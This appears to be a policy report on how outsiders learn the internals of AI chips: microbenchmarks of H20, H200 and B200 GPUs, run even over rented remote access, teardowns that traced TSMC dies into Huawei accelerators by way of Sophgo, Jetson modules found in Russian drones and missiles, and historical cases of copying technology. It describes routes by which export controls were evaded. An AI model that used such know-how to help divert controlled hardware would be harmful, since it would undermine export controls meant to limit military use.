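Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling*, mapped the cores of the H200 and B200. Nvidia chooses which of the H200's cores to switch off according to the defects in each die. The team launched groups of tasks that the chip will only run on neighbouring cores and recorded where they ran. They assigned the remaining cores to clusters by checking which clusters slowed down when those cores were active. The procedure takes under a minute, and its results matched those of a separate debugging tool on every card the team checked. Of 28 H200s, 23 had the same distribution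 of working cores across clusters. The most uneven chip had one cluster with 10 working cores and five with 18.

In *Analyzing Modern NVIDIA GPU cores*, Huerta, Abaie Shoushtary and colleagues (2025) studied the core of the RTX A6000, a workstation card from the generation before Hopper. In one test they timed two arithmetic instructions and changed only which registers (the core's smallest and fastest storage) supplied the inputs. The instructions took five cycles with two odd-numbered registers, six with one odd and one even, and seven with two even. The pattern fits registers split into two banks, where inputs from the same bank have to be read one at a time.

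Huerta and colleagues also found that Nvidia leaves much of the core's instruction timing to software. The compiler marks each instruction with the number of cycles to wait before the next one. When they set that number wrongly, the program returned wrong answers, which showed that the hardware does not check it. A rival designer could use this scheme directly to save storage. They estimate that it needs storage equal to 0.09 per cent of the register file, compared with 5.32 per cent for the conventional alternative.

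The Blackwell results need more caution. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture*, report that a B200 core takes about 11 cycles for a matrix instruction of any size, compared with 32 to 128 on Hopper, and they consider this consistent with a different arrangement of multipliers. But the largest of these instructions involves 256 × 256 × 16 multiplications, or about a million. To finish them in 11.4 cycles, a core would have to do about 92,000 per cycle, while the paper's own throughput figures imply roughly 3,500. The program almost certainly timed how quickly the core could hand over the instruction, not how long the multiplication took. The paper also credits the H200 with 1,515 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about 50% more than Nvidia's rating of 989 trillion.

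### How well the models predict real chips

Researchers test what they have recovered by building it into a simulator, a program that imitates the chip cycle by cycle. They run the same software on the chip and the simulator, then average the percentage errors in the simulator's predicted running times, ignoring whether each prediction is too high or too low.

Huerta and colleagues cut the average error on the RTX A6000 from 32 to 14 per cent over 143 benchmarks. Pan, An and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting the Next Generation of Asynchronous, Distributed GPUs for the AI Era*, report errors of 13.5 per cent for the H100 and 8.9 per cent for the B200. They based parts of their simulator on microbenchmarks, which showed, for example, that Hopper merges up to four requests for the same data if they come from the same cluster of cores.

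Errors of this size are small enough for comparing designs, but they are averages, and Wang and colleagues' finished model of the H20 still overestimated the running time of one common language-model operation by 94 per cent. Adding correct details can also make a prediction worse. The error on one older benchmark grew from 1 to 8 per cent, presumably because earlier mistakes had cancelled each other out. A good match between prediction and measurement is therefore fairly weak evidence that the simulator reproduces the chip's internal structure.

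### What Nvidia already publishes

Nvidia's white papers give the number of cores, memory capacities, peak speeds and number formats. For example, its paper on consumer Blackwell chips has sections on the cores, the memory subsystem and 4-bit arithmetic. Measuring a chip mostly reveals lower-level details that these papers leave out.

| Part | What Nvidia publishes | What measurement adds |
|---|---|---|
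| First-level cache, H20 | 256 KB, shared with working memory | 249 KB usable, in four slices, and the rule for discarding data |
| Second-level cache, H20 | 60 MB | 96 slices in two halves, with about 170 extra cycles to reach the far half |
| Caches for constants, H20 | The names of the parts | Their sizes, and the fact that two of them are one memory |
| Cores, H200 | 132 working cores | The cluster each core belongs to on a particular chip |

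Wang and colleagues' simulations of the H20 give a rough idea of how much public documents and measurements each improve a model of a chip. A model of an older chip, adjusted only for the H20's core count, clock speed and working memory, had an average error of 36.8 per cent. Adding Nvidia's published memory figures reduced the error to 27.6 per cent, and adding the team's own measurements reduced it to 20.0 per cent. Public documents therefore accounted for slightly more than half of the improvement.

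Nvidia documents an intermediate language called PTX but offers no official tool for writing the machine code that its chips execute, so researchers use one that outsiders built. AMD publishes manuals for its machine code, so Huerta and colleagues could look up how AMD's chips wait for data from memory.

Patents, conference talks and research papers often explain why engineers favoured a design, which no timing test can reveal. They are less reliable about what a company actually built. Huerta and colleagues found by measurement that the small cache beside Nvidia's registers resembles a design that Gebhart and colleagues had already published.

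### Who can use the results

Programmers benefit most directly from these measurements. Wang and colleagues used their address formula to keep data in the half of the cache nearest to the core that needed it, which made one language-model routine 10 to 12 per cent faster. Fan and colleagues sped up common routines by up to 22 per cent.

A military user could make the same changes to its own code, but these gains are for single routines, and a whole program would usually gain less. If an entire workload ran 10 per cent faster, 1,000 chips would do the work of 1,100. That speedup would help only an institute that already has access to the chips.

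Measurements of an Nvidia chip can help designers of rival chips even if they have no Nvidia hardware. Pan and colleagues simulated an H100 with a single second-level cache instead of one split in two. The stage in which a language model reads its prompt took almost exactly as long on either version, while a program for analysing networks ran 24 per cent slower with the split cache. A company building chips for language models could conclude that splitting the cache would sacrifice little speed. Others use such measurements to test new ideas. *TileLens* (2026), for example, tested a memory layout on a simulated H200-class chip.

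A designer also has to choose which number formats to support. Nvidia announces which ones its chips support, so the useful thing to measure is how much accuracy each one loses. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran found that moving from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers raised a small language model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by about 8 per cent. A designer can weigh that loss against the circuitry a 4-bit format saves.

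### Is remote access enough?

Almost all of this work can be done without owning the chip. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, rented a data-centre chip through the marketplace Vast.ai and logged in over the network. They had no administrator rights and no access to the chip's built-in performance counters. Using only the clock, they timed the path from each of the chip's 142 cores to 256 cache locations and found delays from 222 to 339 cycles. The resulting map had two nearly identical halves, which fits the way Nvidia arranges the clusters of cores, and was detailed enough to tell two L40s apart. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, tested Blackwell on B200 servers that two cloud companies provided.

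Withholding chips from China has not kept researchers there from studying them. Fan and colleagues, most of whom are at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, measured the B200, whose TPP of about 36,000 is far above the limit for case-by-case review. They had co-authors in Singapore and at Nvidia, so the B200s may never have been in China. If so, the study is further evidence that researchers can measure a chip through remote access.

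The November 2026 rule on remote access is unlikely to change this. The 28 H200s that Fan and colleagues measured have an aggregate TPP of about 443,000, less than 4 per cent of the rule's threshold, and many of the tests need only one chip.

Some users can study a chip's performance without access to the chip. *Microbenchmark-Driven Analytical Performance Modeling Across Modern GPU Architectures* (2026) based its model of the H200 on measurements published by Luo and colleagues. If an approved buyer repeated those tests and passed the results to a weapons maker, the weapons maker would learn little that it could not already download.

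A host can prevent this kind of study by not letting customers run their own programs. Someone who can only send prompts to a hosted model cannot time individual reads from a cache. The L40 study shows that switching off the performance counters is not enough.

### What timing cannot reveal

Different circuits can behave the same way, so a measurement may have more than one explanation. Jia and colleagues concluded from timings of older Nvidia chips that the first-level cache had four sets and sometimes discarded data at random. Wang and colleagues think the four sets were four slices, and that the apparently random losses occurred when a full slice made room by discarding data from elsewhere within it. Huerta and colleagues tried many models of how the core reads its registers and found none that fitted every experiment.

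Even a correct description at this level falls far short of a design. It might include that a cache holds four items in each set, but not the gates that compare the addresses, which an analyst would have to recover from the die as a netlist. It also omits the layout, because a delay of 170 cycles between two parts doesn't show where the wires run.

These tests reveal almost nothing about how a chip was manufactured. If another factory made the same logic on a different process node, a program that counts clock cycles would get much the same results for anything on the die. Power consumption and top clock speed give some indication of how good the process is, but not of the materials, dimensions or steps it uses.

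## Teardowns of commercial chips and captured weapons

Taking a chip apart usually shows which factory made it, which timing tests cannot do. Several companies buy electronics on the open market, dismantle them, and sell subscribers descriptions of the parts, including who made them and how. The most relevant here is TechInsights, a Canadian company whose analysts found dies made by TSMC inside accelerators from Huawei, a Chinese company that TSMC is not allowed to supply.

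### How a teardown works

Analysts first read the labels on the circuit board's chip packages, which give part numbers and, in many cases, date and batch codes. They then open a package and examine the die, where designers often leave a name or number in the metal. This marking is better evidence than the label because a dealer can reprint a package more easily than alter the metal on a die.

To identify the factory, the analyst measures the transistors and wires in a cross-section of the die and compares the measurements with those from chips of known origin. Foundries space their fins, gates and wires differently, and they use different layouts for the memory cell, the small circuit that stores one bit.

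A photograph of the whole die then shows its main blocks. TechInsights' *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis*, a typical example, covers the first version of Huawei's main AI accelerator. The analysts took the processor from an Atlas 300T card, identified the process as TSMC's N7+, and picked out the memory interfaces and the blocks that multiply matrices. The full analysis also covers the wiring layers, memory cells and manufacturing cost.

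This takes far less work than recovering the circuit. An analyst can recognise a block of memory by its regular texture without tracing any wires. One or two samples are usually enough, and a speck of dust on one layer doesn't spoil the result. But the subscriber gets no netlist and could not copy the chip from what the firm provides.

| Finding | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Part and designer | Markings on the package and die | Dealers can relabel packages |
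| Foundry and process node | Measured dimensions, memory cells | Needs known chips for comparison |
| Memory supplier | Markings on the memory dies | Does not show who bought the memory |
| Main blocks | Photograph of the die | Some labels are educated guesses |
| Manufacturing cost | Area of the die, process node | Depends on assumed prices and yield |

The first three findings are usually dependable, but only for the sample examined. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* described photographs of a later Huawei die, the Ascend 910B, and attributed it to SMIC, China's largest foundry. TechInsights, however, found a TSMC die in a 910B. Both could be right if Huawei used two factories. Alternatively, the attribution to SMIC may have been an assumption, since a photograph of a die's layout is much weaker evidence of its maker than a cross-section.

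### TSMC dies in Huawei's accelerators

The United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. Huawei was on the Entity List and TSMC's factories use American equipment, so TSMC needed a US licence to make chips for Huawei. But in 2024 Huawei was selling the most advanced AI accelerator mass-produced by a Chinese company.

TechInsights bought an Atlas 300T A2, one of Huawei's newer cards, and ground down its processor, according to heise online's *Surprise*. It found that TSMC had made the die. Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Processors Were Made by TSMC* (2024) made the finding public in October 2024, relying on people familiar with the unpublished teardown.

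Huawei responded that it had "never launched the 910B chip" (Taipei Times, 2024). TSMC told the Financial Times that it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020, and that it had approached the customer and the US Commerce Department when the order first raised concerns, according to DIGITIMES. TSMC also said it knew of no investigation into itself, according to TechNode's *Huawei AI chip possibly made by TSMC triggering US export control investigation* (2024). These accounts do not show whether TSMC had doubts about the order before it heard of the teardown.

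The customer was reportedly Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Two people familiar with the US investigation told Reuters that a chip TSMC had made for Sophgo matched the one in the 910B (Claims Journal, 2025). TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo after the teardown. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

Sophgo was an accepted TSMC customer and was not yet on the Entity List, so if the reports are right, nobody had to smuggle anything out of TSMC's factory. A foundry makes whatever circuits the customer's layout files describe, and those files need not reveal who drew them. TSMC similarly wrote in its annual report for 2025 that its position in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who ultimately uses its customers' products.

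US rules also barred TSMC from making certain advanced chips for any customer in China without a licence. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters that TSMC should not have made this die for a company headquartered in China, because the design was plainly for AI. By that reasoning, TSMC may have broken the rules even if Sophgo never passed on any chips.

The teardown linked Huawei's card only to TSMC. Linking the die to Sophgo required knowing what TSMC had made for each customer, which a teardown cannot reveal. How the dies got from Sophgo to Huawei is still not public.

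### How many dies Huawei received

Heim estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million chips matching Sophgo's design, and that most of them likely ended up with Huawei. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, by the think tank CSIS, gives a lower figure. Government officials told CSIS that there were more than two million dies and that Huawei had all of them.

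Huawei's next accelerator, the Ascend 910C, combines two 910B dies in one package. CSIS's industry sources said that about 75 per cent of 910Cs survived packaging, so two million dies would yield:

2,000,000 ÷ 2 × 0.75 = 750,000 accelerators

CSIS also cites a reported evaluation by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which found that a 910C ran finished models at about 60 per cent of the speed of Nvidia's H100. At that rate, 750,000 of them would match about 450,000 H100s in running such models. This rough figure assumes that Huawei packaged every die and had enough high-bandwidth memory for them. Even with those assumptions, it is about half the number of accelerators that BIS has since licensed for sale to China.

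The House Select Committee on China (2026), citing SemiAnalysis, valued Sophgo's wafers at roughly $500 million. The maximum fine is twice the value of the transactions, which would explain why Reuters' sources spoke of a penalty of $1 billion or more.

### The official response

In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI-capable chips of 7 nanometres or below to China. Two months later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Sophgo and 15 other companies on the Entity List. BIS explained in *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) that the companies were helping to develop advanced chips that further China's weapons programmes, supplied Chinese public security bodies, and posed "a risk of diversion to Huawei". BIS did not state there that diversion had taken place.

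On the same day BIS issued the due-diligence rule for foundries and packaging companies. Under this rule a foundry must presume that any logic chip it makes at the 16/14-nanometre node or below is a controlled accelerator. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025) describes three ways to overcome the presumption:

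- A designer that BIS trusts attests that the chip's performance is below the threshold.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and verifies the number of transistors.
- An approved packaging company verifies the number of transistors.

The last two routes use a property of the chip that someone else can check, so they don't depend on the customer's word. This matters because TSMC says foundries may be unable to verify a chip's performance independently. Previously, a false product description would have been enough to mislead a foundry, but tens of billions of transistors are harder to disguise.

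The foundry rule drew its worldwide licence requirement from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS stopped enforcing in May 2025. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren argued that BIS had thereby stripped the foundry rule of the requirement that made it work. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, called the rule's status ambiguous, noted that TSMC and other foundries seemed to be following it anyway, and asked BIS to confirm that it was still in force. The Miami Herald reported that two other senators were worried about a related gap through which Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries could order custom chips directly from a foundry.

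BIS revised the foundry presumption in its November 2026 rule on remote access. Designers with a parent company in China can no longer overcome the presumption unless BIS has approved or authorised them, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026). The change applies to far more than AI chips, since phones, televisions and cars also use 16-nanometre chips. TSMC reportedly held several shipments while it checked them, but has not confirmed this.

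Nobody has publicly penalised TSMC, and Moolenaar still described a fine as potential in August 2026. In its annual report, TSMC says that it told US and Taiwanese authorities in October 2024 that a customer's chip might have been diverted, and that it has cooperated with them since.

### Teardowns as an enforcement tool

TechInsights found a very large apparent violation using only a card that Huawei was selling and a laboratory that could identify the die. It needed no subpoena or inspector. A US official could not have learned this from customs records if every document named Sophgo.

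But teardowns reveal diversion late. TSMC made the dies in 2023 and 2024, and Huawei probably had most of them by the time anyone published the finding. The restrictions that followed could only stop further orders.

TechInsights then took apart the 910C and announced its first results in August 2025 (TechInsights, 2025). It concluded that some components still came from TSMC and from the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix (Strom, *TSMC, Samsung components still found in Huawei's Ascend 910C*). The House Select Committee on China (2025) used this finding in the debate over selling H200s to China. Some people argued for more sales on the grounds that Huawei already had a competitive chip, and the committee responded that the evidence pointed to a chip made in Taiwan and South Korea.

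The memory is much weaker evidence of a violation than the TSMC die. News of the US plan to restrict high-bandwidth memory leaked in August 2024, and the restriction came in December. CSIS concluded that Huawei had ample time to stockpile memory legally, mostly from Samsung, although it may have bought some through shell companies. An analyst can tell from a memory die that Samsung made it, but not when it was sold or to whom.

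Teardowns would also do little to catch a buyer who diverted licensed H200s. The Huawei case depended on who had manufactured a die, which was hidden, but the H200's manufacturer is publicly known. A diverted H200 has the same circuits as one in its licensed rack, so someone would have to find it in the wrong place and read its serial number. A teardown would add little after that.

The reports suggest that Huawei designed the die and TSMC manufactured it, so the case also doesn't show that design knowledge moved from the United States or Taiwan to China. Huawei's engineers could examine the finished transistors, as any buyer could, but TSMC kept the process recipe.

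### AI processors in weapons recovered in Ukraine

Ukraine's military intelligence agency (HUR) takes apart Russian drones and missiles and publishes photographs of their foreign parts on a website called War&Sanctions. It hopes this will help other governments cut off the supply. Ukraine has an interest in embarrassing foreign suppliers, but outsiders can check the pictures and markings against the makers' own products.

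Several of these weapons contained Nvidia Jetson modules, small computers for robots and cameras. The Lancet-3, an attack drone, used one to process images and follow targets, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*. HUR later found the newer Jetson Orin in the V2U, a drone that can pick out targets by itself. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* reported another Orin in an upgraded version of the Iranian-designed Shahed.

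In August 2026 HUR said it had identified the same kind of module in a new air-launched cruise missile, the S-71M. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile* (2026) also reports the agency's assessment that Russia still cannot fully replace foreign high-tech components with its own.

### Tracing a recovered part

The missile's chip was marked TE980M-A1, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile*. A marking like this identifies a type of chip, which many modules share. To trace a particular module, investigators need its serial number, or at least a batch code. Fire and impact often destroy the label, and Russian assemblers sometimes remove it first.

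With a serial number, investigators can ask the manufacturer which distributor received the module and when. They then ask the distributor who bought it, and continue from one seller to the next. Each step works only if the company kept records and is willing to share them. The trail often ends at a small trading company or an online reseller, several sales before the weapons factory.

The Nvidia module in the V2U, a Russian attack drone, was inside a Leetop A203, a small computer made in China, according to iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV*. Nvidia's records might therefore lead only to whoever supplied the computer's maker. The maker may have sold the computer to a shop without knowing where it would end up.

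Second-hand sales are even harder to trace. OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* reported that Nvidia responded to the missile finding by pointing out that many resellers offer used Jetsons. After the earlier drone finding, Nvidia had said it would cut off any distributor that broke US export controls. This threat does little to deter someone who buys a used module from a student and posts it abroad.

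Even without a complete trail, a part can help to date a shipment. The module in the S-71M came out a year after Nvidia closed its Russian offices and stopped direct sales there in 2022, so it can't have been old Russian stock. Whoever brought it into Russia very probably broke US export rules, but nothing in the wreckage shows who that was, and the earlier sellers may all have acted lawfully.

### Jetson modules and data-centre accelerators

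Headlines about Nvidia chips in Russian missiles can make it sound as if licensed accelerators are leaking into weapons. The products are very different. A Jetson Orin NX is smaller than a bank card and runs on 10 to 25 watts, while an H200 uses up to 700. Nvidia rated the 16-gigabyte version at launch at 100 trillion 8-bit operations a second, counting the shortcut for zeros. Without the shortcut the figure is about half, which gives a TPP of:

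50 × 8 = 400

That is roughly a fortieth of the H200's TPP and a twelfth of BIS's 4,800 threshold.

Jetsons and H200s also reach their buyers differently. Nvidia sells Jetsons to students, developers and start-ups, and the module in the V2U costs $249. BIS licenses H200s for named Chinese companies, which install them in data centres. The Jetsons found in drones therefore show that Russia can obtain cheap electronics through ordinary shops and resellers, but they are very weak evidence about how an approved buyer treats a server worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

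Investigators would learn almost nothing from wreckage about the military use of H200s. An arms maker could train a target-recognition model on H200s, copy it onto a Jetson and put the Jetson in a drone. Anyone who recovered the drone would find the Jetson, and perhaps the model, but not the H200s, which would still be in a data center. The lack of reported H200s in crashed missiles is therefore no reason to think that the chips are not being used for military purposes.

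Modules recovered from weapons are also weak evidence of reverse engineering. A drone builder can use a Jetson with Nvidia's standard software without learning how its circuits work. Russian arms makers may keep using foreign modules because they can't make an equivalent, but buying one for a few hundred dollars is also much easier than copying it.

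## Historical cases of copying and know-how transfer

Copying a product makes more sense when its makers refuse to sell it or might stop. Several governments have tried to copy computers and chipmaking machines, and their success depended largely on how much of the necessary knowledge came with what they obtained.

### The dispute over imitation

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron described an "advantage of backwardness", in which a country that starts late can use research that others have paid for. The country also avoids their dead ends, because a working foreign product is evidence that at least one approach works. It can then spend what it saves on improvements. International relations scholars have generally assumed that this advantage applies to weapons, and some add that global trade and computer hacking have made copying easier.

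Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that imitation offers much less advantage now than it did in 1900. Copying is cheaper and faster than inventing only if the copier can build up the necessary industry cheaply and the inventor's knowledge spreads before the product is obsolete. Both conditions have become harder to meet as weapons have become more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and each additional component can interfere with the others.

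A copier needs laboratories, factories and trained people, which together make up its absorptive capacity. During the Cold War, a spy ring told the Soviet Union how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. The Soviet Union later bought better machines from the Japanese company Toshiba Machine, which violated Western export controls by selling them.

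Tacit knowledge is what people learn by doing a job and cannot fully write down. An engineer with thirty years in manufacturing may know that one design will be easier to make than another without being able to explain why. Even the original maker can lose such knowledge. When the United States needed more of a material called Fogbank to refurbish its nuclear warheads, it had few records of the process from the 1980s, and most of the people who knew how to make it had left. Making it again took ten years and over $90 million.

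Gilli and Gilli also stress organisational knowledge, which no individual has in full. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35 fighter, so a single defector could explain only a small part of it.

Gilli and Gilli's main evidence is a comparison of two attempts at copying. Germany matched Britain's new Dreadnought battleship within three to five years, even though its navy had held back research on turbines and long-range guns. China took about twenty years to put its J-20 stealth fighter into service, in 2017, and Gilli and Gilli judged it inferior to the American F-22. Yet China had far more help than Germany, since its hackers had taken some 50 terabytes of data, including designs of US stealth fighters, and it had the wreck of an F-117 stealth aircraft to study. It spent about $22 billion on engine development between 2010 and 2015 and still flew some J-20s with Russian engines in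 2018. Gilli and Gilli put the J-20's cost advantage at only 14 to 20 per cent, although the prices they quote ($100–120 million against $143 million) imply 16 to 30 per cent.

The comparison now looks dated. China has since built hundreds of J-20s, fitted them with its own engines and flown newer stealth designs. This doesn't refute Gilli and Gilli, who claimed that China could not catch up at a fraction of the cost and time, not that it would fail, but it does mean that their evidence shows only a delay.

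In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth Seeking Military Technological Superiority* (The Diplomat, 2019), the political scientist Robert Farley objected that Gilli and Gilli's comparison of a battleship with a stealth fighter is a poor match. The Dreadnought combined existing technologies, and Japan and the United States had thought of the design earlier. Farley thought precision-guided weapons were a better modern comparison, and China seems to have mastered those more easily than stealth. Many industrial countries can make cruise and ballistic missiles, so the spread of these missiles depends more on political choices than on technical difficulty. He also noted that Gilli and Gilli leave out export controls and say little about licensed production, in which a foreign company willingly teaches the buyer and which may spread more knowledge than hacking does.

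In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), Gilli and Gilli stressed that some systems have to be nearly perfect. A 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter.

An AI accelerator is far more forgiving in use. A data centre can replace a dead chip, and a country that can make only slow ones can install more of them. Making the chip is another matter, because losses compound from one step to the next. Suppose a process has 600 steps. If each step ruins one die in a thousand, just over half survive, but if each ruins one in a hundred, almost none do:

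0.999^600 ≈ 0.55

0.99^600 ≈ 0.002

For accelerators, then, the argument from tacit knowledge is much stronger for the factory than for the design.

The 2014 testimony in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* attributes China's better weapons to improved manufacturing combined with access to foreign components and technology. A country can make better use of the same foreign sample once its factories improve, so its past failures to copy are an uncertain guide to its next attempt.

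### Soviet copies of IBM computers

In 1969 the Soviet Union and five East European allies agreed to develop a shared family of computers, called Ryad, modelled on IBM's System/360. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978) describes the result as effectively a reverse engineering of the IBM machines. The countries eventually made more than 15,000 Ryad computers.

They wanted to use the large stock of IBM software and to avoid betting on an unproven design. Much of the information was easy to get, because IBM published a great deal and Soviet organisations that had lawfully bought IBM computers could take part in its main user group. Spies also supplied information. According to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980), IBM's technical information, both public and confidential, helped the copiers more than studying its hardware did.

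Ryad computers reproduced IBM's architecture closely. They used the same instructions and data formats, and an East German model, the ES-1040, ran an unmodified IBM operating system.

Copying worked much less well closer to the hardware. IBM's microcode, the stored routines that carry out each instruction, was practically useless to the Soviet engineers because their circuits ran at different speeds. They seem to have tried it anyway in an early model, the ES-1020, which may explain why the first of those machines failed. The original circuit diagrams for the Soviet logic chips were identical to those of a Texas Instruments series, the equivalent of a perfect netlist for a very simple chip, but the factories had problems making them. American makers had learned to keep one transistor switching quickly by adding gold to exactly the right part of the chip. Soviet designers added an extra transistor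 to each circuit instead, probably because their factories could not do the same.

The allies took longer than they expected to copy IBM's software. Western experts judged that duplicating its operating systems took about as long as writing them had taken IBM. Young programmers disliked the tedious translation work, and few people knew how to integrate and test such large programs, which the CIA thought was hard to learn from reading. The copiers also did not deeply understand why IBM had structured its software as it had, and they made no significant improvements to it.

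Reading Western articles could even mislead Soviet engineers. For one large model, the ES-1050, they designed circuit boards with 12 layers, an idea that many of those articles had praised. American designers typically used no more than four layers for such boards because extra layers lowered the yield, and the Soviet engineers may not have known that American enthusiasm for the idea had faded. The machine's circuits also ran extremely hot, and some of the computers reportedly barely worked for long periods after installation.

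East German engineers did better with the same architecture. Their ES-1040 came years after its nearest IBM equivalent but was somewhat faster, and its circuit boards were close to Western quality. The allies worked from broadly the same IBM designs, so East Germany probably did better because it was more skilled at manufacturing.

CIA analysts calculated in *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) that customers received both the first and second generations of Ryad computers seven to eight years after the IBM originals. They added about four years to the gap to allow for quantity, performance and cost. An earlier CIA memorandum, *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, put the project at least three years behind schedule.

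Soviet copies of American microprocessors appeared four to seven years after the originals. Companies outside the Communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, or about 60,000 to 600,000. Low output also slowed improvement, because manufacturers find the production steps that cause defects sooner when they make millions of chips.

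Buying a whole factory did not necessarily solve this. A Japanese company built one in Yerevan to make plated-wire memory, an early kind of computer memory, and handed it over with extensive documentation in December 1976. The plant could make 120 million bits a year but made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, less than 5 per cent of its capacity. The CIA report attributes the shortfall to poor Soviet metal, not the Japanese equipment. The supplier itself stopped making plated-wire memory in 1976.

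The seven-year lag was less of a military handicap than it sounds. In 1985 the CIA believed that the Soviet Union had enough computers for its high-priority military projects, and that other users, including Soviet allies, would face the shortages. But it expected the lack of a supercomputer to hold back demanding work such as ballistic missile defence.

These lags do not measure how much time copying saved. Some prominent Soviet computer scientists had wanted to build on a domestic design, and nobody knows whether that would have been quicker. Copying also committed the Soviet Union to following IBM's later designs, which became harder as IBM moved more of its software into confidential microcode.

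### American advice on Chinese rocket failures

In February 1996 a Chinese Long March 3B rocket crashed seconds after take-off, destroying a satellite made by the American company Loral. Insurers wanted an independent review before they would cover another launch. Loral led the review, which included engineers from the American satellite maker Hughes and several other companies. Loral sent the findings to China without the licence that US law required. Hughes had also advised Chinese engineers after a rocket failed in 1995.

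A 1999 investigation by a House select committee chaired by Christopher Cox found that the Chinese engineers had been blaming the wrong part of the guidance unit and changed their diagnosis after the American review. China already had the rocket and its designs. The reviewers gave it an experienced opinion on which explanation did not fit the evidence, and it could use that opinion within months.

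The Long March's record improved greatly after 1996, but Chinese managers also tightened quality control in those years, and their engineers might have found the fault on their own. The military benefit is even harder to establish. The committee argued that the advice could help China make more reliable ballistic missiles, which share some technology with space rockets. A group of Stanford scholars thought parts of the committee's report went well beyond its evidence. Loral settled the US government's case for $20 million in 2002. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million in 2003.

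The insurers wanted to know why the rocket had crashed. Help given for an ordinary commercial reason like this can transfer missile technology even if nobody involved intends it.

### AMD's licensed processors

AMD announced in 2016 that it would license the design of its server processors to a venture with partners linked to Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker. The venture had two main operating companies. One, which AMD controlled, held the licensed technology and arranged for an outside factory to make the chips. The other, Hygon, which the Chinese partners controlled, designed and sold the chips. AMD expected $293 million in licence fees, plus royalties.

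The first processor, Dhyana, came out in 2018, about a year after the AMD product it resembled. Programmers needed fewer than 200 lines of new code to make the Linux kernel work with it. When the technology site AnandTech tested one in 2020, the chip did integer arithmetic about as fast as AMD's version but was slower at other arithmetic. It also had Chinese encryption functions in place of the usual ones.

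A licence therefore gave the Chinese partners a current design in about two years, whereas the Soviet Union had needed seven or eight to follow IBM. The partners also did not have to learn how to manufacture the chip, which Soviet factories had found very difficult.

In June 2019 BIS added Sugon, Hygon and several related organisations to the Entity List, noting that Sugon had publicly acknowledged military uses of its computers. AMD responded that it had briefed the Defense and Commerce departments from 2015 and that no agency had objected. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had already said that the licence covered only the first generation of the design.

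The listing cut off further help, but Hygon's engineers kept what they had learned. Hygon has since released newer processors and also sells AI accelerators. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of these came from the licence, since competent engineers would have improved over the same years anyway. But the engineers must have learned far more from a complete design, with its makers available to answer questions, than they would have from finished chips.

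### A Chinese prototype of an extreme-ultraviolet machine

ASML is the only company that sells extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype of such a machine earlier that year. People familiar with the project said the team included former ASML engineers and had reverse-engineered the company's machines. Some recruits worked under false names.

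As well as relying on memory, the project used parts from older ASML machines, bought second-hand. It employed about 100 recent graduates to take lithography components apart and put them back together while cameras filmed their desks. Experienced people could presumably tell the graduates which parts were worth the effort.

Reuters reported that the prototype generated extreme-ultraviolet light but had not produced a working chip. Precision optics, which ASML gets from the German company Zeiss, were a major obstacle. The government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

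ASML had its first prototype in 2001, and chips made with its machines reached the market in 2019. Going from prototype to chips in five years instead of 18 would be the kind of large speedup that Gerschenkron's argument predicts, since the Chinese team already knows that the technology works and which kind of light source to build. However, machines called prototypes can be at very different stages of development. As of that report, China had used hired engineers and second-hand parts to get a working light source, but had not solved most of the problems of production.

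### Memory know-how from South Korea

In December 2025, prosecutors in Seoul charged ten people, including former Samsung employees, over the transfer of manufacturing know-how to ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). CXMT is China's largest maker of DRAM, the type of memory chip stacked in the H200. Prosecutors said one former Samsung researcher had copied details of several hundred manufacturing steps by hand. Samsung had spent 1.6 trillion won, or more than $1 billion, developing the process.

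The handwritten notes would have supplied much of the process recipe that a teardown does not reveal. CXMT still had to adapt the process to its own equipment. It was founded in 2016 and began mass-producing that class of memory in 2023, according to prosecutors.

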